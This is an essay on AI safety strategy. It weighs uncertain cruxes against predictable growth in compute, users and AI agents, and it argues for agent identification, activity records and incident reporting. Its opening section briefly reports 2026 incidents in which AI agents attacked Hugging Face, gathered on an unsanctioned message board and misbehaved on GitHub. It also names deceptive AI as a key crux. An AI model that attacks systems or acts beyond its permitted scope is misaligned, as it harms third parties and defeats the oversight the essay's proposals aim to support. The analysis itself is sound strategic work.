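# Predictable trends and uncertain cruxes in AI safety strategy

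## What does it mean to say that AI safety strategy neglects predictable trends?

AI safety strategy is the branch of AI safety concerned with which dangers from advanced AI deserve attention first, and how to divide a limited supply of people and money among the research projects, laws and institutions that might reduce them. Strategists work on very different kinds of questions. A strategist with a free month could study either whether AI will automate AI research by 2028 or how to trace a harm back to one AI agent among millions. An AI agent here is a running session of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line.

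Much has been written on the automation question, and the answer keeps changing. The AI Futures Project forecasts the date of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months of new evidence. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a better model and moved the forecast only slightly earlier.

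Tracing can take a lot of work, as several incidents in 2026 showed. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR (2026) spent roughly $400,000 in AI model credits on its investigation. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that also examined the incident, counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, and OpenAI had to supply more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute misbehaved on the code-hosting site GitHub, the institute had to notify GitHub, the users the model had contacted and other affected parties. These investigators knew whose agents they were looking for, but a victim who cannot tell who was running an agent does not know whom to ask for the logs.

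### Cruxes

In ordinary English, the crux of an argument is the point that decides it. The more technical sense comes from the "double crux" method for handling disagreements, taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and another person rejects it. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about, where the first person would give up A if they learned that B was false, and the second would accept A if they learned that B was true. In CFAR's example, B is the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes.

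B should ideally be more concrete than A and closer to something a researcher could check. If it isn't, the pair can look for a C that B depends on, then a D. CFAR counts finding B as progress even while B remains open, because the two people now agree on what evidence would settle their disagreement. It also advises them to argue about actions where they can, because "we should do X before Y" is easier to assess than "X is better than Y". CFAR hopes the method will help with heavy subjects, and the one example it gives is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

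In CFAR's sense, a crux relates two beliefs, and a double crux relates the beliefs of two people. In AI strategy, the word has come to mean something that relates a question to a decision. The EA Crux Project's *Key Cruxes* defines cruxes as uncertainties on which different beliefs lead to substantially different conclusions about AI safety priorities, though it is an unsigned wiki page and so is mainly evidence of how people use the word. More exactly, a crux is an uncertain question whose answer would change what one should do. If V(a, q) is the expected value of taking action a when the answer to the question is q, the question is a crux for a decision when the action with the highest V depends on q.

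Uncertainty alone does not make a question a crux. A question is a crux for a particular decision, and only if its answer could change that decision. Suppose someone is deciding whether to build an incident-reporting system for AI agents. In this invented example, the system is worth 6 if AI automates AI research by 2028 and 5 if that happens later, while the best alternative project is worth 4 and 3 respectively. The system is the better choice in both cases, so the date is not a crux for this decision, however uncertain it is. The same date could determine whether a student should start a five-year doctorate or take a job now. People who call timelines "the" crux of AI safety usually don't say which decision they mean.

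Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah made an early diagram of the field's cruxes, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). Its arrows run from contested hypotheses to the scenarios and research approaches they favour. One hypothesis, for example, is that AI capabilities will arrive in a sudden jump. A jump would leave little opportunity to correct mistakes, which favours seeking something near proof that a system is safe before anyone switches it on. Gradual progress favours experimenting and fixing faults along the way. If two researchers have chosen incompatible projects, a reader can follow the arrows back to the hypothesis they disagree about.

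Cottier and Shah chose hypotheses that were both important and controversial, and left out premises that the field already accepted. This was the right choice for a map of disagreements. But a strategist who used such a map as a list of things to work on would find no entry for a development that everybody expects. This is the simplest way attention to cruxes might lead to neglect of trends. It is so far only a possibility, since there is no sign in the map that Cottier and Shah meant it as a work plan.

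Five cruxes come up most often in the arguments about strategy.

- When will AI reach a stated level of capability? A forecast of this is called a timeline, and it is best given as a probability distribution, since a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is.
- How fast will AI go from roughly human ability to far beyond it? This is the speed of takeoff.
- How difficult is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseers intend?
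- How likely is deceptive AI, meaning a system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once in use? The wiki of the EA Crux Project puts the range of expert estimates at 5 to 90 percent, which is a measure of disagreement and hardly an estimate.
- Will AI help attackers more than defenders? In a test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe, a freely downloadable model worked out attacks on a browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders might use similar models to find the flaws first.

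Timelines attract the most attention and are also unusually volatile. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts how Rob Wiblin, the careers charity's podcast host, recorded a video on why so many experts now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. A month spent on this crux may produce an answer that holds for only another few months. That is a reason not to rely on the answer, but a fresh forecast may still be useful for a plan that is easy to change.

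### Predictable trends

A predictable trend is a measured development whose direction and approximate rate people can forecast with high confidence over the planning period. Whether a trend is predictable therefore depends on how far ahead the plan looks. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports a regular pattern since 2024, which might be long enough to support a plan for 2028 but not one for 2045.

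People who talk about "AI trends" often conflate the inputs to AI, the world's exposure to it, its capabilities, and its consequences.

The main input is compute, or computing capacity, which depends on the number and quality of specialised chips. Developers use training compute to make a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge quantities of data. They use inference compute to run the finished model each time it answers a user or takes a step in a task. They also use a good deal of compute on experiments that never become products. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for inference.

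The distinction between training and inference compute matters because they raise different worries. Training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, mostly affects how capable the next model will be. Inference compute limits how many copies can work at once. The two overlap, because a model that runs for longer on a hard problem often solves it better. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw compute, so even an accurate chip forecast will be wrong if it is used as a forecast of agent capacity.

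Exposure is the amount of contact between AI and the rest of the world: how many people use it, how often, and how many agents are at work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable current models. How many agents actually run will depend on demand, which they name as the key uncertainty. Without enough demand, the chips might produce a glut.

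Capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, are harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* contrasts future demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, with the supply of chips, which gives a much more concrete picture. Demand depends on capabilities and on how widely AI spreads, both of which are hard to forecast.

Consequences are what happens to people as a result, and simple extrapolation from the other three does not predict them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists figures showing that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, alongside separate research on whether advancing cyber capabilities were affecting people's lives. Researchers have to measure those effects directly, because usage figures do not capture them. As a crude model, if N agents are at work and each causes serious harm at a rate of r per year, the expected number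 of harms per year is N × r. If N grows tenfold while r falls to a tenth, the total stays the same, so a forecast of N alone does not predict the damage. It does help predict how hard harms will be to trace, because an investigator has to find the culprit among more agents as N grows, even if most of them behave perfectly.

### The complaint, in four parts

Versions of this complaint predate the current generation of AI agents. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) observed that strategists by default imagine AGI arriving in a world much like today's, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. One remedy he saw was to reason in general ways that might hold up whatever happened. The other, which he tried, was to list particular changes and check one's reasoning against them.

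Later writers have made this criticism more sharply. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, argues that the AI policy community did not take its own predictions seriously enough in 2023 and 2024. It expected AI to become politically salient but did not plan enough for the consequences. It also wrote laws around compute thresholds while those thresholds were becoming less precise, which Leicht says contributed to the veto of SB-1047, a California safety bill. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* makes a similar point about safety evaluations, arguing that with more foresight, work could have started sooner on a centralised system tied to a trigger for slowing down. Both judgments are made in hindsight, which makes missed developments look easier to foresee than they were.

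It would be wrong to say that strategists who care about cruxes have failed to notice the trends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario about the automation of AI research, projects the world's stock of AI compute in detail. Its writers needed the trend in order to address the crux. If there is neglect, it is neglect of preparation, meaning work whose value rests on a trend continuing, such as incident reporting for AI agents. The complaint then comes to four claims:

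1. The trends are predictable enough, and far enough ahead, to plan around.
2. Preparation for them is undersupplied.
3. Attention to cruxes is one cause of the undersupply.
4. Moving effort from cruxes to preparation would do more good than leaving it where it is.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Forecasts of chip production might be excellent while forecasts of agent numbers are poor, in which case a claim about "the trends" is too broad to be true or false. Or the trends might be predictable and preparation for them already ample, because companies can also see needs that are easy to foresee. A software vendor that expects millions of agents, for example, has a commercial reason to sell tools for identifying them. That incentive is weaker when preparing mainly benefits others, as with shared incident reports.

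The hardest claim to establish, though the easiest to assume, is that work on uncertain questions crowds out preparation for predictable trends. Suppose a hundred people study timelines and five study incident reporting. This doesn't show crowding out, because there might still be only five people studying incident reporting if nobody had ever thought about timelines. Preparation can also be scarce because no funder wants it or because no agency has the power to require it. Leicht's account of AI policy suggests another cause, that people failed to act on forecasts they already had. But the case for moving effort doesn't depend on what caused the shortage. If preparation is short of people, a timelines researcher who switches to it might do more good there, provided that the researcher is good at the new work and the abandoned question was worth less.

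The complaint is most likely to go too far on that last proviso, because an uncertain risk can still be important. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating "speculative risk" as a separate, low-priority category, an idea it finds in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. On this narrow point the objection is sound. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100, which is twice as bad as a certain loss of 50, even if the larger danger is called speculative.

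*AI and the feeling of living in two worlds* compares preparing for the most transformative AI systems to designing a building for the most extreme possible earthquake. The comparison supports taking uncertain dangers seriously. It also shows that people can prepare for an event without knowing when it will happen, just as an engineer can choose the steel for a building without knowing the date of the earthquake.

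The complaint rests on a difference between two ways of setting priorities. Crux-based prioritization means settling, or betting on, the questions that most affect which action is best. Robustness-based prioritization means preferring actions that do acceptably well across many plausible futures. The two would lead the strategist with a free month to different choices only if the date of automation would change what is worth building.

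## How predictable are growth in compute, use and the number of AI agents?

The complaint begins with the claim that the trends are predictable enough to plan around. That is roughly true of the number of AI chips in the world over the next two years, but much less true of the number of agents that will run on them. The agents' capabilities have repeatedly surprised forecasters.

### Computing power

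Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times. Because growth compounds, the uncertainty widens each year. After three years, compute would be 64 times its starting level at the low end of the interval, 125 times at the central estimate and 216 times at the high end. A planner who knows the annual rate to within a fifth therefore faces a more than threefold range in how much compute a leading model will take in three years.

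The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of 5 November 2026. The computing power of the total stock of chips has grown faster, at 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The difference comes from 2023, when sales were growing about sixfold a year. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock has to slow towards the same rate, and it seems to be doing so. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the stock's growth at 2.6 times for one recent year, using a slightly different measure of computation.

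| What grows | Growth per year | After three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | 125× (64× to 216×) |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 43× |
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 36× |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 16× |
| Computing power per dollar spent on chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 3.3× |

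Even for chip sales, extrapolating from the 2023 surge would have produced a badly wrong forecast. A planner who assumed at the start of 2024 that sales would keep growing sixfold a year would have expected quarterly sales at the end of 2026 to be 216 times as large. At 2.5 times a year, the real multiple is about 16, so the forecast would be almost fourteen times too high. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

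Forecasts of compute for the next two years have better support than a fitted curve, because analysts can examine the data centres already being planned or built. A gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, takes roughly two years to build, so the largest sites that could open by late 2028 must already be in planning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. If the trend continued, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so the record will fall behind its trend unless a larger site opens.

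Beyond two years, growth in compute depends heavily on funding. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If that spending also grew 1.7-fold a year, it would approach $5 trillion a year in three years. In June 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects by the third quarter than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but growth would then depend on lenders' expectations of future demand.

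Growth in training compute faces two further limits. First, OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A company that started with a tenth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year, while the total grew 2.5 times a year, would need all of it within five years. Second, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest runs will last a full year around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than that appear unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

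Training compute has also become a poorer guide to how AI companies use their chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Roughly $2 billion of that went to inference, a smaller share than in 2025, when inference took half. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. GPT-5, released in 2025, probably used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5 before it. Someone who forecast OpenAI's total compute perfectly could easily have misjudged how much would go to training, which is awkward for laws that set thresholds in training compute.

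Electricity supply may slow all of this growth. Asianet Newsable reported that the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double the 2025 figure of 485. AI facilities would account for three quarters of the increase, equivalent to 44 gigawatts of continuous use. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. These figures imply that AI's electricity use will grow by a factor of about 1.45 a year. Computing power could then keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year only if each kilowatt-hour did 1.7 times as much computation as the year before.

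That might be possible for some kinds of work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system ran 61,400 agents per megawatt, against 2,600 for the older H200. But the agency also expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold growth back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and developers will not complete all of them. Epoch AI is more optimistic and writes that growth in training compute and its cost looks set to continue through 2030.

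Growth in inputs can fairly be called predictable over about two years. The number of chips will almost certainly increase, and the annual growth rate is known well enough to be useful. A forecast for 2030 needs a several-fold range, and forecasts of how companies will divide their chips between training and inference are less reliable than forecasts of the total.

### Users and tokens

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and passed 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported. Both companies' numbers grew about 1.5 times in the latest year, whereas ChatGPT's grew nearly threefold a year over the previous two years.

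That slowdown was predictable because the supply of people is limited. If OpenAI's weekly users kept growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would reach nine billion in five years, more than the world's population. The number of users is therefore one of the safer things to forecast, but it is becoming less informative.

The amount of AI that each person uses has no such ceiling. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes and an estimated total for all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. Agents probably account for much of this. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already processed, so token counts overstate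 the amount of new work.

Some measures of use are rising too fast to extrapolate, even for planning a year ahead. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's own researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

### How many agents could the chips run?

Li and Bye reached their estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents in four steps.

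1. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that manufacturers can't make enough of. The estimate starts from projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027.
2. Those shipments determine how many chips the industry can produce. Li and Bye count them in units of the GB300, one of Nvidia's best current chips.
3. They multiply the number of chips by the number of agents that one chip can run at the same time. For the most capable models, the result is about 30 to 170 million agents.
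4. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. Multiplying by 4.2 gives the working hours of about 126 to 714 million full-time employees. Epoch AI's own range, from unrounded figures, is roughly 140 to 720 million.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The two estimates are for the same chips and memory, and differ only in how many agents fit on each chip.

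*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a hardware benchmark that replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech reports 57.5 agents per GB300. If Li and Bye used a similar figure for DeepSeek's model, the memory shipments in their analysis would be enough for about 33 million chips, and each chip could run only one to five agents using the most capable models.

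Expensive models run fewer agents because chips have to store and move more data for them. This data includes the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that define it, and a record of everything each agent has read so far. Many agents can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own record. For Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, Epoch AI calculated how much longer records reduce output. Nvidia's current generation of chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second worldwide if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how agents work. Estimates for the leading closed models are also more uncertain because outsiders know little about their design.

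Agents as capable as today's best may become much cheaper to run. Stewart reports research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson showing that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter for three years, or by a factor of 13 a year. An estimated 30 to 60 million agents could run on Claude Fable 5, the most demanding model in the comparison. If the computation per agent falls as fast as the cost, the same chips could run nearly 2 billion agents of that quality in about a year and a half. By then the best model will be a different one, which may be just as expensive to run as Fable 5 is now. A forecast of the number of agents in 2028 therefore needs to specify how capable the agents must be.

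All these numbers are upper limits, calculated as if every chip ran agents day and night. Companies also need chips for training and research. Li and Bye assume elsewhere that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to their main estimate gives 6 to 34 million top-tier agents. Delays in building data centres would reduce the number further.

They name demand as the key uncertainty because the agents would have to earn so much. At current prices, that 20 percent of the compute would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues are growing fivefold a year, faster than those of any company their size in history, but at that rate they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices are falling quickly, and lower prices would close part of the gap without leaving chips idle. The calculation is therefore a reason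 to doubt the high revenue figures more than the high agent counts.

In May 2026, five months before its analysts found a glut plausible, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so a shortage was likely soon. Its estimates of current demand ran from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, a twentyfold range. Supply for agents may also have been growing faster than 3.4-fold, since Li later measured 4.6-fold growth in a year. Over three years, supply would grow 39-fold at the lower rate and 97-fold at the higher one.

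Only the direction of change in exposure is predictable. The range runs from 6 million expensive agents to 1.9 billion cheap ones, a factor of more than 300. That range is narrow enough for plans that only assume "many millions" of agents, which probably includes most plans for tracing agents, but is still too wide for plans that require knowing the number to within a factor of ten.

### What the agents will be able to do

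The best-known measure of AI capability over time is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half.

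METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the project. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

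Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two endpoints alone imply a slightly slower pace of one doubling every 4.2 months. Two more years of growth would multiply the horizon by about 100 at the faster pace, or about 50 at the slower one.

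The measurement has become difficult because models now succeed at almost all of the original tasks, and with so few failures the data hardly constrain the curve. METR (2026) noted that most of these tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks solve the problem, but people have to be timed on them first. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail.

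*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this error matters less for planning than it may seem, because at the current pace it equals only about four months of growth. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

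A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to work that can't be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can score the answer. Epoch AI found recent acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where scoring is easy. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but they can't be used to estimate a doubling time.

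Past forecasts have been poor, and most of the errors were underestimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. When it checked the results in 2025, it found that on four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Four questions are a small sample, and these are related, so one surprise about the general pace of progress could make forecasts wrong on all of them. Still, both groups underestimated progress even though the compute trend had been visible for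 years by 2022.

Extending METR's own trend would also have produced too low a forecast. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and at that rate the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is close to her January forecast. Extending the trend with a generous allowance for acceleration worked quite well here, and her revision may have been an overreaction to one noisy measurement.

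Progress has sped up on other measures too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability had been gaining 6 points a year. To predict the faster rise, a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have needed to foresee a new training method.

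AI itself may cause the next change in the trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to AI research probably explains most of the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. If the estimate is right, the capability trend now depends partly on the crux of when AI will automate AI research, and the sooner that happens, the less useful the last few years' growth rate will be for predicting the next few.

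The lag between closed and freely downloadable models is fairly robust to this problem. According to Epoch AI, freely downloadable models trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Once a closed model shows a dangerous skill, planners can expect the public to have it within about half a year, even if they couldn't forecast when the skill would first appear. The lag could change, especially if Chinese developers stop releasing their models, but relying on it requires much less foresight than predicting when research will be automated.

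Planners can count on AI to keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, but they should allow for a rate between half and twice the recent one. Nobody has shown that progress in AI's judgment follows a steady trend.

### Consequences

Harm has so far been harder to extrapolate than the quantities that might cause it. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and again in September 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. A projection of the number of victims based on the growth in cyber capabilities would have been wrong over those three months. The period is short, though, and a survey of individuals would miss an attack on a company, such as the one on Hugging Face that July.

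A few consequences are easier to predict because they are close to a natural limit. US adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54 percent, close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. It is safe to plan on most people being unable to recognise an AI-generated image by eye.

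## What would preparing for these trends involve, and was it done before the agent incidents of 2026?

A forecast of many millions of agents is useful only if it changes what someone does. A company, regulator or research funder could have started most of the work below in 2024 without predicting when AI will automate AI research.

| Trend | Task | What the task makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Measure rare harms | Noticing a problem that affects one user in a thousand |
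| More compute | Expand monitoring as experiments grow | Spotting trouble among tens of thousands of agents in one test |
| More agents | Identify agents | Finding out who was running an agent that did damage |
| More agents | Keep activity records | Reconstructing what the agent did |
| More agents | Settle liability rules | Deciding who pays |
| More agents | Set up incident reporting | Warning victims and other developers in time |
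| More agents | Study group behaviour | Finding failures that no agent shows alone |
| More capable models | Fix software flaws sooner | Using the months before freely downloadable models catch up |
| More convincing fakes | Attach proof of origin to files | Checking an image without relying on the eye |

### Rare harms among a billion users

ChatGPT has so many users that a rare problem can affect hundreds of thousands of people every week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the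 first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

At the same rates, the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.8 million with suicidal plans and 1.8 million with heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added.

Holding the rates fixed assumes that people who started using ChatGPT in 2026 are similar to those who were already using it in 2025, which may not be true. The 1.2 billion is also a "collective" figure that may include users of other OpenAI products. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

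These are counts of people who seem to be in distress, and many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Whether the chatbot makes things worse depends on how it answers. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. If the true figure was 65 percent and the number of users then grew 1.5-fold in a year, there would still be only about half as many bad responses as before the update. At that pace, growth would cancel the improvement in about two and a half years. The 65 percent is uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

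Rare problems are also hard to detect. A random sample of 1,000 weekly users would include only one or two people with suicidal plans, which is why OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. In real use, even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of users who have suicidal plans and 99 percent of those who don't. Among 1.2 billion users, it would correctly flag about 1.8 million people and wrongly flag about 12 million. Roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false, so a company could not sensibly send an ambulance for each one. It would need a second check, and responses that do little harm when the alarm is false, such as showing a helpline number.

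OpenAI had long tested how its models handled suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025. ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in 2023, so a rate of 0.15 percent would have meant 150,000 people a week. Outsiders could have done this calculation with an assumed rate, but only OpenAI had the conversations needed to estimate the actual rate.

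### Identifying agents and holding someone responsible

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of how developers document their agents. It recorded what was publicly known about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Only one of them, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests to websites. A website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published, which proves which product sent the request. To identify the customer behind it, the website's owner would still have to ask OpenAI, and OpenAI would need to have kept a record.

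The developers of only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise the agent. Six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, which made them look like human visitors. Staufer and colleagues found 21 agents with no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only three agents could watermark the media they generated.

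Records were also patchy. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six provided summaries of their reasoning. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached their limit.

Liability is hard to assign partly because several companies contribute to one agent. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool called Breeze that businesses use to set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. Once a business turns on an agent, an event such as a database change can trigger it with no human involved. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will use an agent for, and the customers can't inspect the model. If the agent does damage, each party can plausibly blame another.

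*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes two legal obstacles. Liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, so there may be nobody liable for a harm that neither the developer nor the user could have expected. When several agents contribute to a harm, a court also has to divide the responsibility. The existing rule of joint and several liability helps somewhat, because it lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. But the victim must be able to name at least one of them, so liability rules won't work well without identification and records.

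Hammond and colleagues expected companies to build communication standards for agents on their own, because these earn money, but to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting. The Index's findings fit that prediction. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, while only one signed its requests. Signing is a newer idea and could just be spreading later, but the commercial explanation seems more likely to be the main one.

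Safety disclosure was poor overall. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as risk evaluations and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers published no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. An evaluation of the underlying model is a weak substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and what its users permit it to do. Disclosure varied widely between products, with all eight kinds of information available for Claude Code and only one for two other agents.

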